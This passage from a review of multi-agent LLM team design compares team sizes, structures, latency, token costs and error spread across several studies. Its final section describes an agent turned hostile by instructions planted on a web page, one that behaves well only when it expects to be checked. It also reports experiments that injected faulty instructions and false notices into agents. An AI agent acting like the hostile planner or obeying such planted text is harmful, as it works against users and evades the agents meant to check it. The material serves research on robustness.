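The logistic curve does not work as a general law, because it can level off but never fall, and several later teams got worse as they grew. The coding teams in CooperBench, for example, did steadily worse as they grew from two agents to four. Kim and colleagues say that growth in teams shows "no significant universal pattern", but the only source they cite for this is a general survey of agents published in the same year as MacNet.

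Their own runs, which tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in teams of up to nine agents, are better evidence. Flash teams did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. Peer-to-peer Pro teams did best with fewer than seven, and centralised Pro teams gained less and less beyond five. The best team size therefore depended on both the model and the structure, even among one company's models.

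### How fast does the work of coordination grow?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to the total number of turns that a team of *n* agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

With an exponent of 1.724, doubling a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, whereas an exponent of 1 would roughly double it. The last column divides the study's limit of 4,800 tokens per attempt by the number of turns.

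| Agents | Predicted turns | Turns per agent | Tokens per turn on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 204 |
| 6 | 69 | 11 | 70 |
| 10 | 157 | 16 | 31 |

An agent can't do much reasoning in 31 tokens. But Flash kept improving up to seven agents, so a fixed budget can't limit teams as strictly as Kim and colleagues conclude. They describe a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents.

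The formula is a poor basis for predictions about larger teams. Kim and colleagues fitted it to the average for each structure in their main experiment, so the data cover only one to four agents. Size and structure also change together, since all the four-agent teams have a coordinator. Among the three-agent teams, independent teams took 11.4 turns and peer-to-peer teams took 26.1, so structure alone more than doubled the number of turns.

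The reported fit is also hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues give an R² of 0.974, but applying the formula to their five published averages, with the coordinator counted as an agent, gives about 0.66. Their range for ten agents, 143 to 172 turns, accounts for uncertainty in the exponent but not for the possibility that the formula has the wrong form.

The number of turns also depends on limits the experimenters chose. Their debates allowed each agent nine turns, and the teams used almost all of them. Under the same rules, ten agents could take at most 90 turns and a final vote, far fewer than the predicted 157. In a debate with fixed rounds, the number of turns grows in proportion to team size, and the amount each agent has to read grows faster.

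### Adding specialists to a single job

A designer can also add agents by giving each one a new role. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Kim and colleagues also used. Their agents work one at a time. Each finishes its part, posts a short summary to a group chat and chooses the next agent from a list of at most three. Every agent reads all the earlier summaries but not the detailed work behind them, so the shared history grows by only one summary per step.

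The three-agent team had a solver, a tester and a summariser, and the tester could send work back to the solver. The five-agent team added an explorer to inspect the system first and an approver to check the result at the end. The seven-agent team also had separate planning and refining roles. Sander and colleagues ran each team three to five times on 89 jobs.

| Agents | Jobs solved with GPT-5-mini | Jobs solved with GPT-5-nano | Tokens written with GPT-5-mini, relative to one agent |
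|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 |

With GPT-5-mini, most of the gain came from the first two extra agents. The next two added 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The differences are even smaller when measured by the share of tests passed within each job, which rose from 51.4% for a single agent to 54.3% for five. The weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing from a larger team. Sander and colleagues infer that extra roles are worth adding only when the model is capable enough.

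The benchmark's time limit may have caused some or all of the decline at seven agents. The benchmark stops any job that exceeds the limit, which happened about 3 times per run with one agent and 50 times with seven. The agents work in sequence, so each new role lengthens the job instead of dividing the work. These results therefore can't be compared directly with those of a star whose workers act in parallel.

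The agents also made little use of the extra checks. In 70% of the five-agent runs with GPT-5-mini, no agent sent any work back. Larger teams were not more reliable either. At every team size, fewer than half of the jobs solved at least once were solved in every run. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept earlier agents' interpretation of the job. If the solver misunderstands a request and the tester checks the work against the same misunderstanding, the approver sees that the two agree.

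### When the next agent adds nothing new

A formula from statistics shows how much such agreement can limit a team. Suppose *n* agents each estimate the cost of a trip and the team takes the average. If their estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *ρ*, the average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

agents with unrelated errors.

| Correlation between errors | 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
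|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a team of any size does no better than two agents whose errors are unrelated. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 raises that limit from two such agents to ten. For a team that averages or votes, making the agents less alike can therefore help more than adding agents.

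The closest figure to a correlation between agents' errors that Kim and colleagues report is a redundancy rate of 0.41 to 0.50. They define this rate in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Neither definition measures correlated errors, since two agents may write similar text because both are right. Their equation suggests that redundancy helps slightly more in larger teams, but rates above 0.50 are associated with a slightly lower chance of success.

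Giving the agents different roles doesn't seem to help much. In another part of their study, Orogat and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the job title of data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer and had it write machine-learning programs for five datasets. The job title made almost no difference. On one dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65.3 without a title and between 65.0 and 65.8 with one. Step-by-step instructions from an expert raised it to about 95.

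Access to different information can matter too. A tool that described the data raised the score on another dataset from 37.3 to as much as 78.6, though it made little difference on some others and lowered the score on one. The experiment tested single agents, so it doesn't show how their errors would combine in a team. Still, it suggests that designers who want agents to contribute different things should give them different methods or information, not just different titles.

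Another option is to mix different models in a team. Kim and colleagues found a small average gain for mixed peer-to-peer teams, but the results ranged from 6 points worse to 6 points better, and chance could explain any of these differences. They credit the gains mostly to the stronger model. Each team's models came from a single company, so they may still make many of the same mistakes.

Diversity matters most when several agents answer the same question. If 100 copies of one model each read a different document, every copy can contribute something new, and the team is then limited by how many of those reports its other agents can use.

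## Which structure finishes sooner?

A team that solves no more tasks than a single agent can still be worth using if it finishes sooner. How soon it finishes depends mainly on how much of the work must be done in sequence.

### The critical path

A job's critical path is the longest chain of steps, measured in time, in which each step must wait for the one before it. No team can finish the job before this chain ends. *LAMaS* (2026), which describes software for building fast agent teams, notes that every call adds to the cost, but only calls on the critical path add to the user's wait.

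In a centralised team, a round ends when the coordinator has read the last report and responded. If all rounds are alike,

latency = rounds × (time of the slowest worker + time of the coordinator)

Suppose the planners for the four-day trip take 40, 45, 50 and 90 seconds, and a coordinator takes 15 seconds to compare their plans. The table shows how long the same planners would take in different structures.

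| Structure | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one pass | 40 + 45 + 50 + 90 | 225 seconds |
| Independent, one round | 90 | 90 seconds |
| Debate, two rounds | 2 × 90 | 180 seconds |
| Centralised, two rounds | 2 × (90 + 15) | 210 seconds |
| Two layers of coordinators, two rounds | 2 × (90 + 15 + 15) | 240 seconds |
| Speaking in turn, two rounds | 2 × 225 | 450 seconds |

The centralised team finishes only 15 seconds before the single agent, although its agents work for a total of 480 seconds. The number of rounds strongly affects the finishing time. If the coordinator accepts three of the plans and asks only the 45-second planner for a revision, the second round takes 60 seconds and the team finishes in 165 seconds. Replacing the 40-second planner with a faster one would save no time, because the 40-second planner is never on the critical path.

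### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how the sequential part of a job limits the gain from extra processors. If *p* is the share of a single agent's time that a team can divide evenly, and *n* is the number of agents, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Speed-up is the single agent's time divided by the team's time. With five agents and *p* = 0.9, the team takes 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28 of the single agent's time, a speed-up of 3.57.

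| Share that agents can divide | 2 agents | 5 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

*How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* points out that the law applies to any activity that people or machines can partly do in parallel, and that *p* is a share of time. Counting steps instead can mislead. If one step out of ten is sequential but takes half the time, *p* is 0.5 and five agents can work at most 1.67 times as fast as one.

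The law leaves out the time agents spend reading messages and waiting for a coordinator. It also assumes that all agents finish their shares of the work at the same time.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Agents with equal shares of the work rarely finish together, because a model may reason for longer on one share or a website may be slow to respond. To estimate how much delay this can cause, suppose each agent's time follows an exponential distribution, in which most times are short and a few are very long. An agent that has already run for a minute then has the same expected time remaining as one that has just started.

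With ten workers running, the first finishes after a tenth of the mean time, on average. Nine are then left, and the next finishes after a further ninth of the mean. This continues until one worker is left, which takes a full mean by itself. The expected time for the slowest of *n* workers is therefore

mean × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

| Workers | Slowest worker's time, relative to the mean | Speed-up on a job split into equal shares |
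|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 19 |

Ten workers on a perfectly divisible job would therefore be only 3.4 times as fast as one. Real agents' completion times probably vary less than in this model, since even the fastest agent needs some minimum time, but an agent stuck on a broken tool can take far longer than the model predicts.

By the same formula, a coordinator that proceeds after nine of the ten reports cuts the expected wait from 2.9 times the mean to 1.9. It could instead start two copies of every worker and use whichever finishes first, which halves the wait but uses up to twice the tokens. Using fewer rounds also shortens the total wait, because the team waits for its slowest worker in every round.

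### Assigned work against self-chosen work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether agent teams follow these rules. They released the study as a preprint in March 2026 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November.

Teams of one to five agents wrote three small programs: a library of mathematical functions, a pipeline for analysing sales data and a tool for drawing vector graphics. Each program had 20 subtasks, each a single Python function in its own file, with tests supplied. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each program had three versions, which differed in how many functions depended on earlier ones.

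| Version | Functions in a chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit with five agents | Limit if the chain runs alongside the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The last column shows that Amdahl's limit is slightly too low for this experiment. The law assumes that nothing else happens during the sequential part, but here one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote independent functions. If every function took equally long, five agents could finish the mixed version in half the time one agent would need.

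In each round, all the agents received a list showing the owner and status of every function, and then replied at the same time. In one condition, a program had assigned the functions before the run and given each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents claimed functions and divided the work among themselves. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran each combination of program, version, model and team size five times, for a total of 675 runs per condition.

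| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Work chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Straggler gap | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Token multiple minus speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The typical team with assigned work took 26% less time than a single agent, while the typical team that chose its own work took 14% more. Assigned teams sped up most on the highly parallel version and hardly at all on the highly serial one, as Amdahl's law predicts. Their speed-up on the highly parallel version was 2.19, below the law's limit, which averages 2.74 over teams of two to five. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of this shortfall, and the Claude teams were not significantly below the limit.

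Teams that chose their own work lost time when two or more agents edited the same file at once, when an agent rewrote a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and when an agent started a function before the functions it depended on existed. In the first round of one run, all three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function. One intended to round to two decimal places and another to three.

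It is unclear how much work the simultaneous edits destroyed. Mieczkowski and colleagues say that agents silently overwrote one another's edits, but they also describe a file lock that blocked the second edit and notified the agent. Some of these conflicts may therefore have used up a round without losing any code.

These teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent communicated but completed nothing. One agent in a four-member Claude team reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked. Idle agents used tokens in other runs too. In a Gemini run on a mixed program, 45% of replies did nothing to advance the work, and some only congratulated a teammate.

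The measured times run until the agents declared the work complete, because the software let them mark a function as finished without checking that it passed its tests. The count of failed tests therefore measures problems during the work, not defects in the finished programs. Mieczkowski and colleagues also discarded runs that reached the limit on rounds and repeated them up to twice. All 91 repeats were for teams that chose their own work, and 60 were with GPT-5.2. Counting the discarded runs would probably have made the difference between the conditions larger.

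### Did flexible teams really avoid stragglers?

The straggler gap is the difference between the slowest agent's time and the average time in a round. It was smaller when agents chose their own work. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that this was because faster agents took over work from slower ones.

That may have happened, but the gap is a weak test of it. The gap compares replies within one round, while agents claim new work between rounds. Teams that chose their own work also had more idle rounds, and agents reply quickly when they only report that they are waiting. If most of a team sends such short replies, the gap can be small even though the team is getting little done.

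Uneven assignments could have the opposite effect. On a mixed program, the agent with the ten-function chain keeps writing code after its teammates have run out of work, so its replies take longer than theirs. Assigned teams had a median gap of 3.91 seconds on mixed programs and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones. Some of an agent's apparent slowness may therefore come from having more work.

The smaller gap saved the flexible teams about a second of waiting per round, but they lost more time than that to conflicts and extra rounds, so they weren't faster overall.

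### What the speed cost in tokens

For each run, Mieczkowski and colleagues subtracted the speed-up from the token multiple, which is the team's token use divided by a single agent's. A result of zero means the two are equal, as when a team is twice as fast as one agent and uses twice as many tokens. The median for assigned teams was 0.02, but results differed greatly between programs. On the highly serial version, assigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and had a speed-up of 1.13.

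Teams that chose their own work had a median speed-up of 1.17, and their extra token use outweighed the speed-up on all three versions. Adding an agent to these teams typically increased token use without saving any time.

### Adding a model as coordinator

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned work centralised, but these teams had no coordinator agent. A program written by the experimenters divided the work before timing began, using complete information about which functions depended on which. It used no tokens, added no time to the run and made no mistakes. The study therefore compares an accurate plan supplied in advance with a plan that agents have to negotiate, rather than a star network with a peer-to-peer one.

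A model doing the same job would have to read the request, work out the dependencies and write the assignments. At the median speed-up of 1.36, a coordinator that lengthened the team's run by 36% would cancel the gain. A single planning call at the start might add far less, but a call in every round could easily add more.

*An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026) compares a single agent, a sequence of agents and a team supervised by a model. Each used Claude Sonnet 4 to write unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code, and attempted 30 tasks three times.

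| Structure | Tasks solved | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 81.1% | $0.083 |
| Sequence of agents | 92.2% | $0.089 |
| Supervised team | 54.4% | $0.308 |

The supervised team had the highest median latency (142 seconds), the highest cost and the lowest success rate. Agha and Miqdad found an information bottleneck at the supervisor in every failed task they examined from this team. They didn't tune the prompts for each structure, so a better supervisor prompt might have helped. The task also gives a supervisor little chance to save time, because writing a test for one piece of code doesn't divide into many parallel jobs.

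In the crafting game that Yang, Nourzad and colleagues used, coordination took time away from the work. An episode ended after a set number of game steps or a set amount of real time, whichever came first, so slower decisions left fewer chances to act. The table shows how many steps teams running on GPT-5.4 completed.

| Structure | 3 agents | 6 agents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.8 | 68.4 | 31% |
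| With a leader | 68.2 | 46.0 | 33% |
| Speaking in turn | 54.2 | 21.2 | 61% |

Even agents that never exchanged a message completed fewer steps in a larger team. The game could not advance until every agent had a plan ready, so a larger team was more likely to be waiting for a slow agent. Teams with a leader completed fewer steps than independent agents at both sizes, but doubling the team reduced the number of steps by about the same proportion for both. The reduction was much larger when agents spoke in turn, as one would expect when each extra speaker lengthens the critical path.

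The lost time explains only part of the difference in results. Three independent GPT-5.4 agents scored 809 points, compared with 267 for a team with a leader, and they scored about twice as much per step. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did better with a leader despite the delay. Its six-agent teams averaged 142 points with a leader and 87 without. Scores varied widely over the five runs in each setting, so this reversal may be due to chance.

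### The coordinator can choose a slower path

Two teams with the same graph can have very different critical paths. Vals AI tested two models on programming, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and gave both the same short instruction for leading a team. Each model had to build 50 web applications and could run up to five subagents at once. The speed-ups in the table are ratios of the median times.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team | Speed-up | Cost relative to the single agent |
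|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 12.4 minutes | 11.9 minutes | 1.04 | 2.5 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 38.4 minutes | 27.6 minutes | 1.39 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 20.3 minutes | 26.6 minutes | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 74.7 minutes | 174.1 minutes | 0.43 | 5.1 |

Sol divided each application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually began by writing a description of how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before, which lengthened the critical path. Neither Opus team scored significantly higher than its single agent, despite the description and the extra testing.

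Most of the extra cost came from rereading context. Each subagent has its own context, which contains the specification and the subagent's work so far, and the software resends that context to the model at each call. In the Opus teams at maximum effort, subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

A team can still be the better choice for a user who would accept a lower score to finish sooner. At medium effort, a Sol team passed 84.9% of the tests in 11.9 minutes, for $3.07 per application. A single Sol agent at maximum effort passed 89.0% but took 38.4 minutes and cost $4.82. A single Opus agent at medium effort passed 91.5% in 20.3 minutes for $4.08, so changing the model can matter more than adding agents.

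### Delay that comes from the software

A team with a good structure may still be slow because of its software. To separate the two effects, Orogat and colleagues asked Concordia and several other frameworks "What is 2+2?" 50 times each, using GPT-4o-mini. Concordia took half a minute to answer. The question needs no coordination, so almost any delay beyond that of a direct call to the model must come from the framework or from variation in the model's response time. To remove the model's share, they timed the model calls separately and subtracted them from the total.

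| Set-up | Median latency | Time outside the model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call to the model | 0.50 seconds | |
| Minimal version of Concordia's design | 0.52 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| LangGraph | 0.55 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| CrewAI | 0.74 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Agno | 0.90 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| OpenAI SDK | 1.28 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Concordia | 30.6 seconds | 28.6 seconds |

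The minimal version shows that Concordia's delay comes from its implementation, not its structure. The extra model calls explain little of the delay, because Concordia made three calls per question and they took less than 10% of its time. Prompt length doesn't explain it either, since OpenHands, a coding framework, sent the model almost as many tokens and took 0.66 seconds.

The OpenAI SDK took two and a half times as long as a direct call, but its own code accounted for only 0.02 seconds. The rest was time spent waiting for the model, which was answering the same trivial question in every set-up. A study that timed two structures on different frameworks could therefore find a large difference that the structures did not cause.

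In a 20-minute job, a few hundredths of a second per call are negligible. A delay like Concordia's would matter if it recurred in every round, because five rounds would add more than two minutes.

### Training agents to shorten the path

Designers can also train a coordinator to delegate in ways that save time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a latency penalty only to steps on the critical path. Penalising every step would be simpler, but it would discourage useful work that doesn't delay the answer. Suppose a flight search takes 20 seconds and a hotel search running at the same time takes 60. The penalty falls on the hotel search, since a shorter flight search wouldn't produce the answer any sooner. If training cuts the hotel search below 20 seconds, the penalty moves to the flight search.

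A system trained only for speed could learn to answer immediately but wrongly, so the method minimises latency subject to a minimum accuracy. It uses Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the minimum into an adjustable penalty. When accuracy falls below the minimum, the penalty grows until improving accuracy counts for more than saving time. The related *LAMaS* platform adds a controller that makes decisions while the team runs. Developers can also apply this training to GDesigner and AgentDropout, two existing systems that design their own communication graphs.

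A different approach measures the critical path without rewarding a shorter one. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main research agent together with the subagents it calls, using a method named LEAD-RL. The reward depends on the final result, and each subagent gets credit according to what its report contributed. To measure speed, the study compares all the steps the agents take with those on the critical path:

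idealised speed-up = total steps ÷ steps on the critical path

Suppose the main agent takes 4 steps and three subagents take 10 each. The total is 34 steps and the critical path is 14, so the speed-up is 2.4. If the subagents take 25, 3 and 2 steps instead, the total is still 34, but the critical path is 29 and the speed-up falls to 1.2. More subagents can't shorten this path unless they take over some of the 25 steps.

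However, adding agents can raise the ratio without shortening the user's wait. For example, two more subagents that each repeat the 25-step search would raise the total to 84 steps and the idealised speed-up to 2.9. For this reason, *From Delegation to Coordination* interprets the ratio alongside answer quality, total tokens and critical-path length.

*SwarmBench* (2026) also found that running more agents at once does not necessarily save time. It tested how well models direct a swarm, a coordinator with many subagents running at once. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept the most subagents running at the same time. But its parallelism gain, the time its agents' work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took, was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents count as running even while they wait for one another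 or repeat the same work, which doesn't help finish the task.

A team with a high parallelism gain can still be slower than a single agent, because the gain compares the team's time with how long the same work would take in sequence. If a team has a gain of 3 but does four times as much work as one agent would, the user waits a third longer.

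## What happens when an agent is wrong, faulty or hostile?

A straggler delays its team, but an agent that delivers wrong work, or none at all, can make the whole task fail. The best protection depends on how the agent fails.

The planner for day two of the four-day trip may make an *honest error*, such as misreading a price of 140 dollars as 104. A second look at the same page would probably catch that. A *persistent fault* is harder to catch. If the planner's hotel search returns prices in euros and the planner treats them as dollars, it will repeat the mistake every time it checks, so the team needs another source. A *hostile* planner works against the user, for instance because it has read a web page where an attacker planted instructions. It can answer objections and behave well whenever another agent is likely to check. The planner may also *stop responding*, which adds no false information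 to the trip plan but may leave the other agents waiting.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) calls both faulty and hostile agents Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may send unreliable information. The other agents see only the messages, so they can't tell whether a false one was sent by mistake or on purpose.

In principle, the structures should cope with these failures in different ways.

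| Failure | Independent | Centralised | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner makes an honest error | The error stays in that day's plan, unchecked | The coordinator may catch it | Any other planner may catch it |
| A planner has a persistent fault | Every draft of that day has the error | The coordinator needs a second source | The others can outvote it if their sources differ |
| A planner is hostile | It can't influence the other planners | It has to get past the coordinator | It can try to persuade every planner |
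| A planner stops responding | One day is missing | The coordinator can reassign the day | The others need a rule for who takes over |
| The coordinator fails | No coordinator to lose | No other agent has the whole plan | No coordinator to lose |

### What the amplification factors measure

Kim and colleagues report often-quoted figures for how much each structure amplifies errors relative to a single agent: 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for peer-to-peer, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These figures cannot be ratios of task failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

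Kim and colleagues estimate the factors from the tokens in the agents' execution records. They say the factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, but define them only in words. This description is hard to reconcile with the highest factor, which is for independent teams. Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures in those teams, which took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

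Kim and colleagues publish success rates, which allow a more direct comparison. The last column shows each structure's failure rate divided by that of a single agent.

| Structure | Amplification factor | Tasks failed | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer-to-peer | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
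| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Peer-to-peer teams have the second-highest factor, yet they failed slightly less often than single agents. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but in the published averages only independent teams fall in that range. The task also affects the ratio more than the structure does. For centralised teams, the ratio was 0.57 on financial analysis and 1.66 on crafting.

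There is better evidence that checking helps in the rates of particular kinds of error.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Independent teams made each kind of error about as often as single agents, as one would expect if they neither corrected nor spread mistakes. Centralised teams left out information about a third as often as independent teams, but made only a fifth fewer numerical errors. Hybrid teams had the highest rate of numerical errors (26.4%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to rounding errors that spread between agents.

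The amplification factor also did little to predict success. In the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, its main effect was far from significant (p = 0.658). A term that multiplies the factor by the single-agent score had a p-value of 0.022, but it isn't significant after correction for testing 19 terms. The equation uses a single factor for each structure across all benchmarks, so it would be hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the structures.

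### A model of how errors spread

Kim and colleagues counted ordinary failures and didn't follow any single error through a team. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, did so by treating a false claim like an infection. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it along each outgoing channel with probability *β*. An agent that holds it also drops it with probability *δ*, perhaps because it notices a contradiction. If *sᵢ* is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim, its probability in the next round is

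(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ))

where the product ∏ covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. If *β* is 0.3 and an agent reads messages from two others that hold the claim, it picks up the claim with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

While few agents hold the claim, the number of holders eventually grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. The claim therefore spreads if

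β × ρ > δ

Here *ρ* is the network's spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. It describes how fast messages multiply if every agent forwards whatever it receives to all its neighbours. In a fully connected team of ten, each agent has nine neighbours, so *ρ* is 9. In a star with nine workers, one message from the coordinator becomes nine, and each worker then sends one back, so the number of messages grows ninefold every two rounds. That averages to a factor of 3 per round, so *ρ* is 3. In a two-way chain, most agents have two neighbours but those at the ends have one, and *ρ* is about 1.9.

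Suppose each message has a 10% chance of passing on the claim, and an agent has a 50% chance of dropping it in each round.

| Ten agents | Spectral radius | β × ρ | Growth per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | The claim spreads |
| Star | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | The claim dies out |
| Two-way chain | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.69 | The claim dies out |

If the rates are the same in every structure, a fully connected team is by far the most exposed. But Xie and colleagues also estimated the rates and found that they differed between structures. They gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, running each structure twenty times.

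| Five agents | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 |

The codeword spread through each channel in the star at almost twice the rate it did in the fully connected team. This nearly offsets the star's smaller spectral radius, so the product of transmission rate and spectral radius is similar for the two structures.

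The difference may have several causes. A worker in a star reads only the coordinator's message, while an agent in a fully connected team divides its attention among four. The model also treats each message as an independent chance of infection. If an agent ignores the codeword in one message, it will probably ignore it in the other three, and the fit can only account for that by lowering *β*. The fit also starts every agent with the same probability of holding the codeword, so it ignores where the codeword began. A codeword that starts with the coordinator can reach every worker in one round, which would raise the fitted rate for the star.

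The spectral radius therefore can't rank structures alone, because the chance of passing on an error also depends on the structure. If both fitted rates stayed the same with ten agents, the product of rate and spectral radius would be 3.3 for the fully connected team and 2.0 for the star. But if the fully connected team's rate fell in proportion to the number of messages each agent reads, its product would stay at 1.48, and the star would be more exposed to spreading errors. Xie and colleagues did not run this test with ten agents.

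The one-way chain shows another limit of the rule. Its spectral radius is zero because no message returns to an agent that has already seen it, so the rule predicts that the codeword will die out, but the codeword had reached 92% of the agents by the end. The rule describes whether an error keeps growing over many rounds, and an error needs only four hops to pass through a chain of five agents.

Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, which probably explains why the fitted recovery rates are close to zero. Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test on six common agent frameworks, with three or four agents in each team. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's system instructions. The notice spread to every agent in five frameworks and to 89% of agents on average in the sixth, even though several of the teams had a reviewer. However,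 models learn to treat system instructions as authoritative, so an ordinary mistake in a message might spread less easily.

### Planted faults on older models

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared structures by making one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed.

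| Structure, as Huang and colleagues name it | Systems and number of agents | Faulty agent | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | The programmer | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

The order was the same with both models and both ways of planting faults. But the "hierarchical" teams may have done better mainly because they had more than one answer to choose from. MAD has two debaters and a judge, so when one debater was faulty, the judge still saw the other's answer. In the linear teams, the faulty programmer wrote the only version of the code. Huang and colleagues also credit the higher-level agent's access to several versions of the answer. A linear team with two programmers might have lost much less.

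The mix of tasks may also have widened the gap. Planted faults lowered scores by 22.6% on programming but only 4.7% on translation. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones were tested only on programming, while both hierarchical systems were tested on all four types of task. Depending on how the paper averages its results, the linear and flat scores may therefore give more weight to programming, the task most affected by faults.

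Better models don't necessarily make a team safer. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions to make it introduce mistakes, the average loss was 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed the harmful instructions more reliably, whereas the GPT-3.5 agents sometimes failed to make mistakes, particularly when other agents asked them for corrections.

Planted errors occasionally improved the result, by up to 12.1% for MAD on judging text quality. An obvious mistake may have made the other agents check more carefully.

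### Faults that leave a plausible answer

Later work covers faults that Huang and colleagues left out, such as broken tools and garbled messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduces communication faults at different stages of a task and compares each run with a matched fault-free run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 records from five agent systems, covering ten types of fault, along with fault-free runs.

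Matched runs matter because a faulty team often produces output that looks normal. As *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out, a task sent to the wrong agent can still yield a plausible answer, and a final score doesn't show which decision failed or how far the error spread. Suppose the flight planner receives a garbled date, but the traveller's budget allows only one flight, so the trip still comes out right. An experimenter who looked only at the result would conclude that the fault did no harm, even though the same fault could ruin the next trip.

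### Can honest agents outvote hostile ones?

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can agree when some members lie. In the classical setting, a group of *n* can tolerate *f* such members, called Byzantine, only if *f* is less than *n*/3, so a group of seven can tolerate at most two.

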